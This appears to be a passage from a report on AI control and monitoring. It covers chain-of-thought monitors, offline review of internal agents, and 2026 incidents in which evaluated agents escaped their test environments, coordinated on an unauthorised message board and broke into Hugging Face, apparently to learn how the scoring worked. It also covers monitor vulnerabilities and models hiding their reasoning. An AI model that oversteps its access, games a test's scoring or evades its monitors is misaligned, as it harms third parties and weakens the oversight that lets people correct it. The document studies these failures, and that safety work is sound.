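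People who called for monitoring also gave other reasons. Anthropic built Clio to learn how people used Claude and to find misuse. In January 2025, METR argued for monitoring internal use because of the risks of theft, misuse by employees and sabotage by agents. In August 2026, OpenAI called for stronger monitoring during training, citing the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. Published reasons may be incomplete, but models' awareness of being tested was not prominent in any of these.

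Researchers first responded to test awareness by doing more work on testing. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5's suspicions that it was being tested as mainly an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. AISI worked on better simulations, and others built benchmarks for awareness itself. Even Williams and colleagues, who turned to real traffic, listed awareness as only one of three faults in existing tests. The other two, that tests covered too few situations and that those situations were unrepresentative, would apply even to a model that couldn't recognize a test.

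Models' awareness of being tested made it harder to defend testing without monitoring. It also gave developers a new use for deployment data, which is to check the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned tests during its safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks. The developer needed records of real use to make this comparison, and it cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

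## Monitoring that allows for a misaligned model

A developer that can't fully trust a model's good behaviour in tests can ask how much harm the model could do if it were misaligned. Research on this question is called AI control. Its methods limit what a model can access and check what it does, so that people can get useful work from the model without first establishing whether it is aligned.

*Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, describes alignment and control as two broad ways to make a model safe to deploy. Alignment research aims to make models behave as intended, and control research aims to detect and stop them when they don't.

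*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly sets out Google DeepMind's plan as two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. The second is to prevent severe harm even if that training fails, mainly through monitoring and restrictions on access. This second line treats the model as an untrusted insider, an approach borrowed from computer security. In much the same way, a bank tries to hire honest clerks but also limits how much each of them can transfer and keeps records of what they do.

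### Useful but limited models

Monitoring looked futile in the treacherous turn scenario because a patient AI would give monitors nothing to find until it was too strong to stop. Control researchers don't require monitoring to work against an AI that strong. They focus on an earlier period, when models are capable enough to be useful but can't yet defeat every safeguard around them.

If a patient deceiver acts during that period, a monitor may catch it while people can still respond. If it waits, it does useful work and causes no harm, though the developer doesn't learn that it is misaligned. The developer benefits either way. Control doesn't need to raise the probability that the model is safe, which passed tests could never raise above a ceiling in the earlier calculation.

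A weak monitor can be enough if the harmful project is long. Suppose a model would need 20 suspicious actions to sabotage a research project, and a monitor has a 10% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. The chance that it recognises at least one is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the model needed only two actions, the chance of catching it would be 19%. Monitoring therefore protects less as models learn to do more damage in fewer steps. It would also protect less if the monitor tended to miss the same kind of action every time.

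Shah and colleagues don't claim that their plan would work for arbitrarily capable systems. They assume that general ability won't jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, so developers can test safeguards for the next models on slightly weaker ones. But they think progress could become very fast in calendar time if AI automates AI research. Developers would still have to detect and respond to problems before they caused irreversible harm, which is one reason Shah and colleagues expect AI to do more of the oversight.

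They also agree with Bostrom that people can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them, so they treat monitoring as something to prepare in advance.

### Why this work came late

Until recently, control research had little to control, because few AI agents were useful enough to write and run software inside AI companies. Such agents can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions can do little harm unless a person acts on the answers. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on LessWrong, warned that companies were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests, apparently without monitoring most of this use. It called on companies to at least log all internal use, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up anything worrying. METR had criticised the focus on public release on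 similar grounds.

Monitoring also requires reading the logs. If a person took ten minutes to review each agent run, ten million runs would take more than 800 people working full-time for a year. OpenAI's coding agents had already completed tens of millions of runs. Reviewing most of them became practical only when language models could read transcripts cheaply and understand them fairly well. Shah and colleagues consider monitoring particularly promising because it should get better as AI improves.

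The other development was that models began to write out their reasoning at length. Records of an agent's actions can be ambiguous, since an agent that deletes a file might be tidying up or destroying evidence. Its written reasoning may show which it was doing.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that this text gave safety researchers a new opportunity. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its co-authors.

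Older models could reason step by step when asked, but training had shaped this reasoning, like everything else they wrote, to look helpful and harmless. Developers reward newer reasoning models mainly for reaching a good final answer and usually try not to grade the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads this reasoning, usually alongside the model's actions, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate further. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such a monitor might work:

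- **Necessity.** Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person might when multiplying two eight-digit numbers. If causing a catastrophe takes long and careful planning, some of the plan should appear in the text.
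- **Propensity.** Models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. This is less dependable, because a later model might not have the habit.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it caught by the share of acceptable behaviour it left unflagged. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero on this measure, although its plain accuracy can be high when misbehaviour is rare. But, like accuracy on a balanced benchmark, the score doesn't reflect how rare misbehaviour is in real use.

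Korbak and colleagues also caution that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it prevents harm. False alarms matter less if the response is easy, such as having the model try again, than if an engineer has to look into each one.

A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of a model's intentions than a suspicious one. If the model can do something harmful without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text doesn't show that it has good intentions. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended chain-of-thought monitoring as an additional layer of safety, and wanted developers to measure and publish how well it worked.

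### How companies review their own agents

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about monitoring the agents their staff use. Its researchers knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

Both companies have AI models review transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged cases and decide what to do. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because the review happens after the agent has acted. It can reveal that an agent has been sabotaging research for a week, but it can't prevent the first act of sabotage.

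The companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kinds of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard some of them first.

The difference could be large. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' output, and its monitor flags 90% of attacks. Later filters keep 70% of the flagged attacks, and human reviewers recognise 80% of those as serious. The whole system would catch:

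0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 40%

The company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the detection rate for each stage and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also points out that these rates mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do. Nobody can confirm that resemblance without having seen a misaligned model attempt an attack.

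### A break-in during a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had intended them to work separately. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

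The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. OpenAI found in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
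|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
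| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers |

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but it used them mainly on its staff's coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also covered many of its main training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging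 Face. An alert at that point would have left ample time to stop them.

The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them. Staff had linked the June alert to agents using a message board, yet the evaluation continued. OpenAI's leaders did not learn how significant the message board was until later, so part of the failure was in how the company handled warnings.

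### Why the tests needed monitoring

A hacking evaluation can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Testers switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, then reward persistence in getting around obstacles. They may repeat the exercise thousands of times, and some tasks may be impossible. A company that monitors customers closely but not these tests is overlooking a setting where a break-in is unusually likely.

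Anthropic made the same mistake. On 30 July, it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar summarising Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

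Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. In September, Anthropic also said that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

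These incidents weaken the case for evaluating models instead of monitoring them. Tests before release failed to predict the behaviour and gave it a chance to cause harm.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. The most serious alerts go to staff on call day and night. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses what went wrong in June, because staff are now expected to stop when they are unsure.

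Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. It asked outside testers who work with less restricted models to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to check beforehand that each task has a solution.

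By late October, OpenAI's monitoring system had several layers, according to Business Today. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents can examine a whole transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. The system covers all of OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

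An incident in September gave a better indication of how this might work than the replay had. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. The September detection doesn't show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

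The monitors may also have weaknesses their developers don't know about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that many outside organisations besides Hugging Face were involved.

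### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

Much of this monitoring relies on models continuing to write down their reasoning in language people can follow. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile for several reasons. Models trained mainly on whether they reach the right answer may drift away from ordinary language. Developers may train models to produce shorter or more presentable reasoning, which then reflects the models' decisions less faithfully. New architectures may let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

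Developers can accidentally train on a model's chain of thought, which could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic works hard to avoid such training, but found that configuration errors had caused it in a fraction of its runs. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 while it rebuilt the software.

Early measurements were fairly encouraging. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, which suggested that they might also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models were somewhat better at controlling it, but further training after the initial stage quickly made models worse at it.

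Later results were less favourable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models could control their written reasoning and how much they could do without it. Models that were better at predicting text could solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers concluded that models "will become harder to monitor" through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but called both measures imperfect proxies.

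Chain-of-thought monitoring may already be getting less reliable. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The essay predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what companies now use it for. It also criticises OpenAI for having no promising alternative. OpenAI has since added probes, which are a partial answer, but it isn't yet clear how well they would work if the written reasoning stopped being useful.

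*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already concluded that significant advances were needed before this method could support a strong safety case. It suggested training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text that a monitor could use, and testing which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. If a model can't do them without it, a monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to catch an attempt. Testing before release would then help establish when monitoring can be trusted.

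This objection is a good reason not to rely on one kind of monitoring, but a weaker reason to invest less in monitoring overall, because developers can still inspect a model's actions, network traffic and internal activity.

### Whether preventing incidents does harm

Another objection is that monitoring could prevent the public incidents that put pressure on companies and governments to solve alignment. If monitors quietly stop every harmful action a badly misaligned model attempts, a company can keep using the model without fixing it, and outsiders may never learn how badly it would have behaved.

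The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI let its tests continue after the warnings in May and June, but the July break-in led to a pause in training, an outside investigation and much stricter rules. If a monitor had stopped the agents on 9 July, OpenAI might have restarted the test, and few people outside the company would have heard about it.

But the September incident suggests that a contained failure can also have consequences. OpenAI stopped it early and still paused training of its most capable models, the company's second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company may have reacted so strongly only because of what happened in July, so the case doesn't fully answer the objection.

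Allowing real incidents in order to learn from them also harms those who never agreed to the risk, such as Hugging Face. The harm is likely to grow as models become more capable, until one incident is beyond recovery. Requiring companies to report serious attempts that their monitors blocked would preserve much of the information and some of the public pressure that real incidents create, though a blocked attempt would probably alarm the public less than a successful one.

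Monitoring can also help with alignment directly, because developers can use what they find to correct the causes of misbehaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs that a model was learning to exploit its training process, so it discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible. After the July break-in, OpenAI searched old training records and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one run.

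Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained directly on a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. When Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

### What these monitors don't look for

Nearly all the recent growth has been in monitoring for misbehaviour by the model, particularly inside AI companies. OpenAI's technical report lists deception, cheating, exploiting rewards, taking data, getting around safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour as targets of its chain-of-thought monitors, but it doesn't list effects on users.

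Google DeepMind's plan also covers misuse, and includes monitoring for people who try to obtain dangerous capabilities. But Shah and colleagues leave out harm that a model causes by mistake, because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle most of it. They also exclude harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, which would often require new norms or institutions to address. These limits are reasonable for a plan about severe harm, but they mean that more control research could leave much of the earlier imbalance in place.

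A companion app could pass all these checks while its users became lonelier. The model would be doing what its developer intended, and its reasoning might contain only sincere attempts to be kind. Companies could use the same transcript reviewers to look for flattery or growing dependence, which would probably cost little once the system was running. But the reviewers would see only the conversations, and the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after the July incidents don't include studying the users themselves.
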